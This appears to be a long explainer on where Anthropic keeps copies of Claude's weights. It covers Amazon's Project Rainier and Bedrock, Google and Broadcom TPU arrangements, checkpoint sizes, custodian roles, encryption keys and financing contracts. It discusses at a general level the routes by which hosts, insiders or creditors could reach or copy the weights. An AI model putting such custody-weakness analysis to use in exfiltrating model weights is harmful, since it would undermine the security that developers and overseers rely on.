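# Where Claude's weights are kept: Anthropic's cloud and data center partners and the security of the copies they host

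## Why Claude's weights sit on hardware that other companies own

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in reply to a request. Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, develops the models and sells access to them. Each model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights, suitable hardware and serving software can run the model without Anthropic's misuse filters or monitoring, and Anthropic can't cut them off.

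Most of the machines that hold Claude's weights belong to other companies. Anthropic publishes no list of where it keeps the weights, but it does name the chips it uses. In April, Anthropic (2026) stated that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, all of which are accelerators (chips built for AI computation). A model can answer requests only while its weights are in the memory of the chips running it, so copies of Claude must exist in data centers that cloud companies operate, at least while the machines there are running Claude.

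Anthropic rents because it needs more of this hardware than it could buy. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes from the filing that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun by June 30. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, competitors, shareholders and customers, and that they may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs. That warning concerns commercial information rather than access to the weights, which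 depends on who controls what at each site.

### What weights are and how much room they take

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce the next token, the computer puts the text so far through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. They start out close to random. During training, software has the model predict the next token of a text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of tokens. Later rounds often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Serving, or inference, uses the finished weights to answer requests without changing them.

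The size of a model on disk follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Model weights are often stored at two bytes per parameter. At that precision, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its Claude models, so this figure is an example and not an estimate. AMD lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, at 284 billion parameters, which take up 568 gigabytes at two bytes each or 284 gigabytes at one.

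Drives are too slow for a chip to fetch the weights from them as needed. A fast solid-state drive delivers perhaps 10 gigabytes a second, so reading 2 terabytes would take more than three minutes, and the chip would need the weights again for the next token. The memory attached to an accelerator is hundreds of times faster. Some designs use only a fraction of their weights for each token (13 billion of the 284 billion, in DeepSeek's case), but the selection changes from token to token, so operators keep the whole set loaded. *Confidential Computing Primer*, a guide from the Canadian AI company Cohere, notes that weights pass through GPU memory whenever a model runs, so protecting the server's main processor is not enough.

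A large model rarely fits on one accelerator. AMD's MI355X, a GPU that Anthropic uses, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the illustrative 2-terabyte model would need at least seven of them, and in practice a server of eight. A "copy" of a model can therefore mean either a file in storage or a complete set of weights spread across the memory of several chips.

### From the training cluster to the serving fleet

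A model is trained on a cluster of thousands of accelerators, each holding a slice of the weights, with fast links between them. Chips fail often at that scale, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. A checkpoint meant for resuming training also contains data that the software tracks for each weight. Under a common recipe, such a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes for the trillion-parameter example. Someone who only wants to run the model can discard the extra data and keep the 2 terabytes of weights.

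Reinforcement learning spreads copies of a model across machines before training has finished. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips both to serve customers and to generate "rollouts", a model's attempts at tasks during training. A machine that generates rollouts needs the whole current model in memory, as a serving machine does, and the training software must keep sending it updated weights. Some copies on a host's machines are therefore likely to be of models that Anthropic has not released. These copies may take up a good part of the hardware, much of which would be missing from a list of the places where customers can use Claude. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute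 spending in the first half of 2026, while most of it went to research and development.

Once Anthropic settles on a final checkpoint, engineers convert it for each type of chip that will serve it, because chips differ in memory size, in the number formats they handle well and in how they connect to one another. The engineers cut the weights into slices that fit the chip, sometimes round them to fewer bytes, and supply kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on that type of chip. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had degraded Claude's answers. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it explained that each hardware platform "has different characteristics and requires specific optimizations". Anthropic wants users to get the same quality whichever chip is used, so, as InfoQ (2025) noted, its engineers have to validate every infrastructure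 change on all the platforms.

That labor used to limit how many kinds of hardware a company could sensibly use, but AI now does much of it. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models got prompt processing for a single model working on AMD's chips in about three days, when such work previously took up to 12 months. Prompt processing is only the first stage of answering a request, so the three days don't cover a full conversion. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives a broader but less exact account, in which Tom Brown, who heads computing at Anthropic, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal serving software running on AMD hardware. If conversion stays this quick, software will do little to limit how many companies host Claude. Anthropic is also planning its own chip, according to SiliconANGLE's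 *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026), which would add another kind of hardware that the software has to support.

A converted copy of the weights is still worth stealing. Putting the slices back in their original order is routine, and although rounding permanently removes some precision, the model remains accurate enough to sell to customers.

The last step is copying the converted weights to the serving fleets. Machines load the model when they start, and fetching terabytes from another continent at every restart would be slow, so operators normally keep a stored copy near each fleet. Each group of chips then loads the weights from that copy into its memory. At eight chips to a copy, a fleet of 80,000 chips would hold 10,000 working copies of the same model. (These numbers are again illustrative, since Anthropic does not publish its own.) The copies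 are identical, so anyone who obtained one would gain nothing from a second, and the number of copies matters less than the number of different organizations and systems around them.

### The orchestration layer

In its S-1, as Forlini quotes it, Anthropic describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work across Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips at its different cloud providers. The company says the system took "years of significant investment to build" and credits it with lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier. In July, when AMD announced its partnership with Anthropic, Brown gave the engineering reason for using varied hardware, which is that it lets the company "map the right workloads to the right hardware". Long training runs, rollouts, quick chat replies and overnight batch jobs make different demands on memory and on the links between chips.

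Software can send a request to a group of chips only if the right model is already loaded there or can be loaded soon, so Anthropic can shift work from Google's chips to Amazon's at short notice only by keeping converted copies of the weights with both. It is uncertain how widely the company copies each model in practice. Anthropic's description fits both a system that routes individual requests from second to second, which would need every popular model in many places at once, and one that divides up capacity by the month, which could keep some models with a single host.

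### Five roles a custodian can hold

A host is an organization that owns or runs the building or machines that hold a copy of the weights. "Custodian" is a broader term for any organization whose position gives it some practical ability to reach a copy, with or without permission. Cohere's *Security Model* names four parties to an ordinary hosted AI service: the infrastructure provider, the serving layer, the model provider and the service operator. That division suits a cloud company that owns everything beneath its software. Claude's hosting also involves landlords and financiers, so it helps to separate five roles: owning the building, owning the chips, running the low-level system software, holding the encryption keys, and running the model service.

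A data center's owner has a say over its doors, its power and who can approach the racks. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reported that two large investors, Macquarie and GIC, will own a set of new US data centers that Anthropic rents. A landlord like this normally can't log in to the machines but can get physically close to them. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the dangers that NVIDIA's protections for running workloads do not cover.

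A company can own chips purely as a financial position. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes from the chip designer Broadcom that finance Anthropic's chip rent. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment site Augment, reports that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging debt for a special-purpose company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Such a company has a legal claim on the hardware but probably has no engineers working near it. Its rights begin to matter when a lease ends or a tenant defaults and the machines change hands. Drives keep their contents until someone wipes them, although accelerator memory is lost when the power goes off. SpaceX, by contrast, is an operating company that owns the Nvidia GPUs it rents to Anthropic, and it could hold other roles at the same site.

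Low-level system software means the firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Whoever runs it has the most direct technical route to the weights. Cohere states that, without special hardware protection, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, describes how a cloud host can inspect the memory of a customer's rented virtual machine. Anthropic has worked on this problem with the security firm Pattern Labs, now named Irregular. Their *Confidential Inference Paper* covers the confidentiality of both the model and users' data, and includes restricted operator access among the guarantees a service provider should give. Irregular calls confidential computing (hardware that hides data in use from whoever runs the machine) an "emerging"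 way to secure weights. The word is fair, because a company can design such a system without yet running it across every fleet.

Encrypted weights cannot be used without a key. In a reference design from NVIDIA, the weights reach the data center encrypted, and a key-release service provides the key only after checking that the hardware and software there are genuine and unaltered. Whoever controls the key therefore decides which machines can decrypt the weights. This arrangement protects the weights most when the key holder and the host are different companies, because a host that also administers the keys could approve any machine it chose. NVIDIA accordingly lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not stop.

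The company that runs the model service controls the software that loads the weights and answers requests. It decides who can deploy new code beside the model and what the logs record. Its software needs the weights in readable form, so the company has access to them by design, even if few of its employees can use that access. Customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud companies' own model platforms, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, but the company that bills the customer is not necessarily the one that runs the service.

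One company can hold several of these roles, and as many as five companies can share them at a single building. Forlini reports that under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's program for its own data centers, outside partners will obtain the land, power and facilities and keep managing the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity.

### Partnerships from 2023 to late 2026

The list of companies that could hold these roles was short for some years and then grew quickly. The minor news site gentic.news dates Amazon's first investment to 2023. Google's involvement is older than its entry in the table suggests, because Anthropic called the partnership "longstanding" when it expanded its use of TPUs in October 2025. Anthropic also described a strategy of three chip platforms at that time. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) dates the Microsoft and Nvidia agreement to November 18, 2025,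 and Converge Digest identifies the hardware on Microsoft's cloud as Nvidia GPUs. AMD's chips later became a fourth platform.

Two newer agreements show that a partner's name alone does not reveal where the weights are kept. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reports an August 2026 computing agreement with Nscale, a data center company. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* reports that the October agreement with Akamai, best known for speeding up websites, covers work for CPUs, or general-purpose processors. Large models seldom run on CPUs, so Akamai may never hold a copy of Claude.

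| Date | Partner | Chip type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Amazon | Trainium |
| October 2025 | Google | TPU |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Nvidia GPU |
| November 2025 | Fluidstack | — |
| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPU |
| April 2026 | Amazon (expansion) | Trainium |
| May–October 2026 | SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | Nvidia GPU |
| July 2026 | AMD | AMD Instinct GPU |
| August 2026 | Macquarie and GIC | — |
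| August 2026 | Nscale | — |
| October 2026 | Akamai | CPU |

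## Amazon: the Project Rainier clusters and Claude on Bedrock

Anthropic describes Amazon Web Services (AWS) as its primary provider for training and cloud computing. AWS machines hold copies of Claude under two arrangements. In the first, Anthropic rents Trainium chips and runs its own training and serving software on them, including at a group of data centers named Project Rainier. In the second, AWS runs the models itself and sells access through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon owns the hardware in both cases, but different people can access the weights.

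### Project Rainier as a machine

Project Rainier is built from Trainium2 chips, which Annapurna Labs, AWS's chip division, designed for training AI models. According to Amazon, each server holds 16 of these chips, and four servers form a 64-chip "UltraServer". Direct NeuronLink connections join the chips inside an UltraServer. A second network, Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects UltraServers within and between data centers.

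The reason for two networks lies in how software divides a large model. Chips that share the arithmetic for one layer must swap partial results constantly, so the software keeps them on the fastest links. Groups of chips that each hold the whole model can work on different training text and swap only the resulting corrections to the weights, which tolerates a slower connection. Data Center Frontier's *Amazon's Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale* (2025) credits each UltraServer with several terabytes of fast memory, so an illustrative 2-terabyte model would fit in one. At one copy per UltraServer, a cluster of nearly 500,000 chips has room for about 7,800 copies. (Amazon also writes of "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, which would take well over a million chips and doesn't match its own count for Rainier.)

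Amazon says Rainier covers multiple US data centers and names one location, St. Joseph County, Indiana. Data Center Frontier, citing the New York Times, reported that the Indiana campus could grow to 30 buildings. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025), a Semafor article, places the cluster in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Indiana is certain because Amazon names it, and the other two states are likely.

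It is less clear how closely the sites in the three states work together. Data Center Frontier describes distant sites operating as a single training system, whereas Amazon claims only that EFA runs across data centers, which could mean neighboring buildings. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber, roughly the distance from northern Indiana to central Mississippi, while neighboring chips can exchange signals in millionths of a second. A training run across those states would therefore work best if each site kept a complete copy of the model and sent only updates to the others. If Anthropic trains this way, there is a full copy of its newest weights in every participating state.

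### From half a million chips to several gigawatts

Amazon announced in October 2025 that Rainier was fully operational, with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips and more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its earlier models. It expected Claude to be running on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of that year. Albergotti reported that Claude was already running on 1 million, all of them in Rainier.

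The companies' later figures don't fully support that. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, but Amazon still said Rainier had nearly half a million. Either Amazon repeated an old number or about half of Claude's Trainium2 chips are at sites that Amazon doesn't count as Rainier. In the second case, Claude's weights are probably also at Amazon sites that Albergotti didn't list.

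The April statements accompanied a new agreement for up to 5 GW of capacity, under which Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years. Ron Diamant, the Amazon engineer who leads Trainium's design, told Albergotti that Rainier needed roughly 1 GW, so the full agreement would add about five times Rainier's power. The part with a date is nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026. The agreement also covers the future Trainium4, an option on later generations, and tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor.

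Chen and Patel found that Anthropic already uses Trainium3 to serve customers and run rollouts. It is unclear how much of the promised gigawatt is running in early December. New generations of Trainium create more conversion work for Anthropic's engineers but don't add another custodian of the weights, because Amazon designs and runs all of them. The agreement's expansion of serving in Asia and Europe has more effect on where the weights are kept, because it will place additional copies outside the United States.

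### Serving by day, training in the evening

Albergotti also reported that most of the chips do inference, and that Anthropic uses a portion of them for training runs in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when more requests arrive.

The software pauses a training run by saving a checkpoint and clearing the chips, which then load a finished model. In the evening, it clears the finished model and reloads the checkpoint to resume training. The same chip may therefore hold part of a released model during the day and part of an unreleased one at night.

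Training checkpoints are probably stored near the chips. The 12-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take 16 minutes to move over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Anthropic could store checkpoints in another state, but sending every one across the country would tie up the link and delay each restart. Rainier's sites therefore very likely hold both serving copies and training checkpoints, and an intruder who reached the storage at one of them might find unreleased models.

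Training models and serving customers at the same site also makes it harder to isolate the machines from the internet. A company can disconnect a cluster used only for training almost completely, but a cluster that serves customers has to accept their requests, even if these pass through several other machines first. Good network design can separate the two kinds of work inside one building, though Anthropic and Amazon have said little publicly about how they do this at Rainier.

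The schedule dates from October 2025 and may have changed since. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that rapid growth was hurting reliability at peak hours, and that growth would leave fewer chips free for training during the day. The schedule also appears to conflict with Downing's report that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending. Rainier may do more serving than the rest of Anthropic's hardware. Or Albergotti's "inference" may include rollouts, in which case many of the chips that seemed to be serving customers were running models still in development.

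### How Bedrock holds and runs Claude

Bedrock's copies of Claude belong to a separate system. Amazon says that more than 100,000 customers use Claude through Bedrock and that Bedrock does most of its inference on Trainium. Anthropic's developer guide, *Claude Platform on AWS*, lists AWS as the operator of everything behind Bedrock, including the usage limits and the processing of customers' data.

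AWS divides its cloud into accounts, each with its own resources and access rules. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps a dedicated "model deployment account" for each company whose models it offers. AWS deploys the models from these accounts, within its own cloud, and the companies that made them can't access the accounts. AWS re:Post's *is there any documentation on how aws bedrock can be hipaa eligible*, a 2024 help-forum page that quotes AWS documentation, gives an older description. It also describes AWS running models that developers hand over, but says each developer uploaded its models to an escrow account and Bedrock's own account had permission to call them.

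Anthropic sees very little after the handover. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Anthropic personnel "have no access to the inference infrastructure". AWS does not share prompts or answers with Anthropic, and the 2024 description also said that Anthropic could not access Bedrock's logs. Anthropic presumably receives usage totals so that it can be paid.

This shifts the job of catching misuse to AWS. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's strongest models, for up to 30 days so that software can search it for abuse, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Some developers require human review as a condition of offering their models on Bedrock. Amazon's staff do that review, and the developer never sees the content, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

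Anthropic has no access to the machines that run Claude on Bedrock, so it cannot monitor the network traffic leaving them. If someone stole a copy of Claude from Bedrock, Anthropic would probably depend on AWS to notice and report it. To remove an old model from Bedrock, Anthropic would have to ask AWS to delete the copy and would need some evidence that AWS had done so. The contract may well cover both situations, but those terms are not public.

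AWS also limits its own employees' access. Requests in Anthropic's current format go through Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference engine. HKU SPACE's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a repost of an AWS article, describes a system that AWS operators cannot sign in to. Mantle lacks the usual remote administration tools and accepts only software updates with a valid signature. The parts that handle model weights also use attestation, a cryptographic check that a machine is running approved code.

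These measures make it much harder for one dishonest or careless engineer to copy the weights. They constrain AWS as a company less, because AWS writes Mantle's software and, as far as the description shows, approves the updates. In principle, enough AWS employees acting together could produce an approved version that behaves differently, or a court order could force AWS to do so. Anthropic could prevent this if each update also needed its approval, but the published descriptions don't mention such a requirement. Mantle's guarantees also don't automatically extend to the older Bedrock service for Claude listed in Anthropic's developer guide.

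### Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs

On May 11, AWS opened Claude Platform on AWS, another way to buy Claude, to all its customers (AWS, 2026). Anthropic operates the service and processes the prompts and answers. AWS checks the customer's identity, sends the bill, and labels the service a third-party offering. Anthropic releases new models there on the same day as on its own platform, whereas Bedrock follows AWS's schedule.

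| | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the model | AWS | Anthropic |
| Processes prompts and answers | AWS | Anthropic |
| Handles sign-in and billing | AWS | AWS |
| Where the model runs | AWS-controlled infrastructure | Anthropic-managed infrastructure, possibly outside AWS |

Anthropic and AWS both tell customers that Claude Platform on AWS processes data outside the "AWS security boundary". That boundary marks which company is responsible for the system, not necessarily where the hardware is. Anthropic's guide warns that requests may go to its "primary cloud" without naming the provider, but in April Anthropic described AWS that way. A request may therefore leave AWS's area of responsibility and still run on a Trainium chip in an Amazon data center, in an account that Anthropic administers. It could also run on another company's hardware, since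 the guide says customers' data might not reside in AWS.

The service has its own pool of capacity, separate from both Bedrock and Anthropic's direct service. It does not necessarily add a new custodian, because Anthropic could assign the pool from machines it already rents. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the prospectus, which describes Anthropic managing its computing capacity as a "single, fungible pool". Bedrock has to be an exception in practice, since Anthropic cannot manage machines that its staff cannot access.

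### What Amazon's chip designers can learn about Claude

Amazon reports that engineers from Anthropic and Amazon's Annapurna Labs talk "on an almost daily basis" about topics ranging from low-level optimization to the design of future chips. Anthropic also gives Annapurna feedback from Claude's training workloads. Some Amazon employees therefore know things about Claude that an ordinary landlord or cloud company would not.

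Most of that work doesn't require the weights. To speed up a multiplication, an engineer needs to know the size and format of the tables of numbers, the order of the steps and how much data moves between chips. Multiplying tables of random numbers of the same size usually takes about as long as multiplying the real weights. The real weights can still matter, because some errors appear only with particular values, and in models that use only part of their weights for each token, the weights determine which chips are busiest. Even then, Anthropic's engineers could run the full model themselves and pass on only the failing calculation or the timing measurements.

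Claude's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect, is more likely to be exposed. Anthropic keeps these details secret, and they would interest Amazon, which develops competing models. They would also somewhat help anyone who stole the weights to reconstruct the program that uses them. But nobody can work out the trained weights from the architecture alone. Neither company explained in its April announcement what Anthropic shares or which Annapurna employees may see it.

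### The contract and the investment

The prospectus gave more exact terms for the April commitment. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon through April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, found the same minimum in the amended filing of November 2 and calculated an average of about $11.0 billion a year.

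Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach of the contract and fails to repair it. If Anthropic lost confidence in AWS's protection of the weights, it could presumably move them elsewhere, but it would still owe the money unless the security lapse counted as a serious breach. That depends on security terms that are not public.

Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. By June 30 it had invested $18 billion, according to Amazon's quarterly report, as cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Of that, $8 billion was through notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $10 billion was through preferred stock. Amazon valued the whole position at $238.7 billion on September 30, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026).

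The agreements limit Amazon's ownership to 12%, although Amazon can waive the limit. About $6.2 billion of its older notes have not converted to shares because that would have taken Amazon past the limit. Amazon's shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, so even a larger stake would not let it order Anthropic to hand over a model.

The investment encourages Anthropic to keep more of its computing with Amazon. A further $15 billion of financing becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. The public version of the agreement leaves out the size of those targets.

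Zinner, Rijo and Sean describe no published terms that give Amazon a right to Claude's weights, and they mention no pledge of the weights as security for Amazon's notes. Amazon can be repaid for the notes in cash or by withholding money that it owes Anthropic. AWS must have some license to run Claude for Bedrock's customers, but a license to run a model in a service is much narrower than permission to inspect it, train on it or keep it after the contract ends.

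None of the 33 prospectus exhibits that Rijo lists is a cloud hosting contract with Amazon, though they include financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google. The filed agreements have many blacked-out passages, but US rules allow a company to black out only information that it considers both confidential and immaterial. A right for Amazon to take the weights would be hard to call immaterial, so those passages are unlikely to contain one. Any terms on access, inspection and deletion are more likely to be in the unpublished hosting contract.

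### Who holds the five roles at Amazon

| Role | Chips that Anthropic rents, including Rainier | Claude on Amazon Bedrock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns the building | Amazon (probably) | Amazon (probably, at most sites) |
| Owns the chips | Amazon | Amazon |
| Runs the low-level system software | Amazon | Amazon |
| Holds the encryption keys | Unknown | Amazon (probably) |
| Runs the model service | Anthropic | Amazon |

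Amazon probably owns Rainier's buildings, since it designs its own data centers, but cloud companies also lease space, so some sites may have a landlord. Amazon's role in the chips and system software is clearer, because it says it builds its own hardware and controls the technology from the chip to the software that runs on it. Anthropic's programs run on top of that hardware and system software on the machines it rents.

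The least certain detail is who controls the encryption keys. In Bedrock, AWS has to load readable weights without help from Anthropic's staff, so AWS most likely controls the keys. An automatic system could instead release an Anthropic-owned key to approved machines, but the published descriptions of Bedrock don't mention one. At Rainier, Anthropic could itself hold the keys to its stored checkpoints and serving copies. That would protect the weights on a stolen drive, but not weights in use on machines whose system software Amazon runs.

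## Google and Broadcom: TPU capacity in Google's cloud and outside it

Amazon owns the AI chips it designs and runs them in its own cloud. Google also designs AI chips, but other companies own and house some of those meant for Claude. Anthropic rents some of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) in Google Cloud, much as it rents Trainium chips from Amazon. It leases others through Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, for use in data centers that Google doesn't operate. Google also sells access to Claude on its own model platform. Google's control over the weights differs across these three arrangements.

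### Three rounds of TPU agreements

In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million TPUs and said it expected the deal to bring well over 1 GW of capacity online in 2026. That is at least 1 kilowatt per chip, including each chip's share of the cooling and networking. It is unclear whether all of this capacity is running in early December.

The second round came on April 6, when Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027 and mostly in the United States. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) puts the amount at about 3.5 GW. According to Tom's Hardware, a Broadcom filing to investors makes the expansion conditional on Anthropic's continued commercial performance, so Anthropic could get less than 3.5 GW if its business slows.

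The prospectus added a third round, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates that this capacity will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much the suppliers deliver, at what prices, and how Anthropic deploys it. Zinner notes that Google is only one of the suppliers. Some of these TPUs may therefore also be outside Google's cloud.

That estimate appears to be separate from the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, a figure in KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story from October 1. Anthropic counts the lease as a commitment but leaves the estimate for 2028 to 2031 out of its table of obligations.

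### One partnership, two contracts

Anthropic's April announcement presents the new capacity as a single partnership with Google and Broadcom and doesn't explain which company will run the machines. The prospectus describes two contracts. One is a hosting agreement with Google, which Sean says the companies signed in March 2026 and amended through October. The other is an equipment lease, and Rijo found that it requires an Anthropic subsidiary to pay Broadcom quarterly fees.

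Under a hosting agreement, Google supplies working machines along with the building, power, repairs and the software that Anthropic's own software runs on. Under an equipment lease, Anthropic gets only the hardware and has to arrange the rest, which it does through its Anthropic Direct program.

Press coverage often merges TPU capacity in Google's cloud with capacity outside it. *标杆“芯片融资”交易* (董), a Chinese report from June that relays Bloomberg, has a headline in which Anthropic leases TPUs from Google, but its text describes a lease from the special-purpose company that Apollo and Blackstone financed.

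It is also unclear how the million chips from the October 2025 deal are split between the contracts. Anthropic presented that deal as an expansion of its work with Google Cloud, but by April it was referring to an existing relationship with Broadcom, so some of the million may have come through Broadcom.

### Renting TPUs inside Google Cloud

The core of a TPU is a grid of multipliers. Software loads a block of weights into the grid, streams the numbers that represent the text through it, collects the results and loads the next block. Anyone who controls this software can copy the weights.

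In Google Cloud, a customer normally rents a virtual machine on a server with TPUs attached. Anthropic can install its own training or serving programs there and decide which of its employees may log in. Google runs everything underneath, including the firmware, the hypervisor, the network that connects thousands of TPUs, and the tools that detect and restart failed machines. A customer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated more control, but Google would still administer the hardware.

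Google needs no special remote access to these machines because its engineers already manage them remotely, as they do for other customers. Those engineers could reach the weights unless Google's internal rules and technical barriers stopped them.

Google almost certainly owns most of the TPUs in its cloud. Broadcom has a long-term agreement with Google "to develop and supply custom TPUs", according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, and will also provide networking and other components for Google's AI racks through 2031. Supplying parts gives Broadcom no routine way to log in to Google's machines. Like any chip supplier, Broadcom could in theory hide a flaw in a chip, but extracting weights that way would also require getting them out of Google's network.

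### The Broadcom lease and who owns the chips

In June, Apollo and Blackstone completed about $35 billion of financing for the special-purpose company that owns the leased chips. Of that, $30 billion is senior debt that Broadcom guarantees, and $4.5 billion is riskier debt without the guarantee. Atlas SP Partners, a part of Apollo, put in $800 million of equity, about 2% of the total, which 董 says in effect makes it the owner of the chips.

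If Anthropic stops paying rent for a certain period, the special-purpose company can sell the chips to repay its lenders. Broadcom must cover any shortfall on the senior debt. TPUs depend on software from Google, so the most likely buyers would be Google or another company that already uses them.

This financing covers only part of the leased capacity. Another Chinese report, 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*, puts the first purchase at a little over 1 GW. At about $35 billion per gigawatt, 3.5 GW would cost roughly $122 billion, close to the $125.2 billion lease. The lease may cover the whole April expansion, although the match could be a coincidence. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, called the June deal the first of many, so similar special-purpose companies may come to own the remaining chips. Until then, Broadcom is the most likely owner. The exhibits name Broadcom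 as the recipient of the lease fees, while the June reports name the special-purpose company as the lessor, and the published accounts don't fully explain how the two leases fit together.

Broadcom has also agreed to finance up to $42 billion of the rent. Anthropic can pay a quarterly fee by issuing Broadcom a note, a promise to pay later, but cannot draw the money as cash. Interest accrues at 9% a year, or 13% during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period", and Anthropic adds it to the debt every quarter. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can name another company to provide the financing in its place. Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its shares started trading.

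The notes could cover about a third of the five-year lease, but KSL reports that certain defaults could make much of the remaining rent due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. In April, Anthropic placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more.

The weights are at risk when the leased hardware changes hands, because the servers' drives may still hold checkpoints or serving copies. A careful tenant would encrypt those drives from the start and destroy the keys before returning the hardware. Destroying keys is quick, and Anthropic might have no time for a slower method if a creditor were taking back the equipment.

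### What Google could still reach on a leased TPU

On the leased chips, the low-level system software probably belongs to Anthropic or to the company that operates the site for it. Global Data Center Hub reports that the prospectus lists Fluidstack, a data center company, as providing development and operations services. "Operations" can mean anything from replacing broken parts to administering every server, and Fluidstack would have a direct route to the weights only if it administered the servers.

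TPUs use Google's software whether they are in Google's cloud or outside it. A program normally communicates with a TPU through a Google library that contains the chip's compiler and driver. Google has traditionally distributed this library only in compiled form, so outsiders can't easily inspect it. Google presumably supplies the firmware too. Anthropic may have negotiated access to the source code, but it still relies on Google for code that handles readable weights.

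Supplying code is different from having remote access. If Anthropic controls the machines, it can test each new version of the library, choose when to install it, and block the machines from contacting Google. A malicious version could then read the weights but would have no easy way to send them out.

Google could have some remote access for maintenance. It might receive health reports on the chips, such as temperatures and error counts, which contain no weights. Crash reports are riskier because they can include a snapshot of memory that holds a fragment of the model. A remote login for Google's repair engineers would expose far more, since it could give Google much of the access it has in its own cloud.

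The companies have not said publicly which of these arrangements, if any, apply to the leased TPUs. Anthropic has good reason to refuse Google a login, since one aim of leasing is to depend less on its competitors. But Google kept most TPUs in its own data centers for years, and leasing them out puts its chip design in a building where other companies can examine it. It may have asked for some oversight of the hardware in return. Most plausibly, Google provides software and support without standing access to the machines, though nothing published confirms this.

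### Claude on Google's model platform

Google sells Claude to its cloud customers through the platform that Anthropic called Vertex AI in April 2026. Customers choose a model and a region, send requests to an address Google provides, and pay through their Google bill. They never receive the weights and have no servers to manage.

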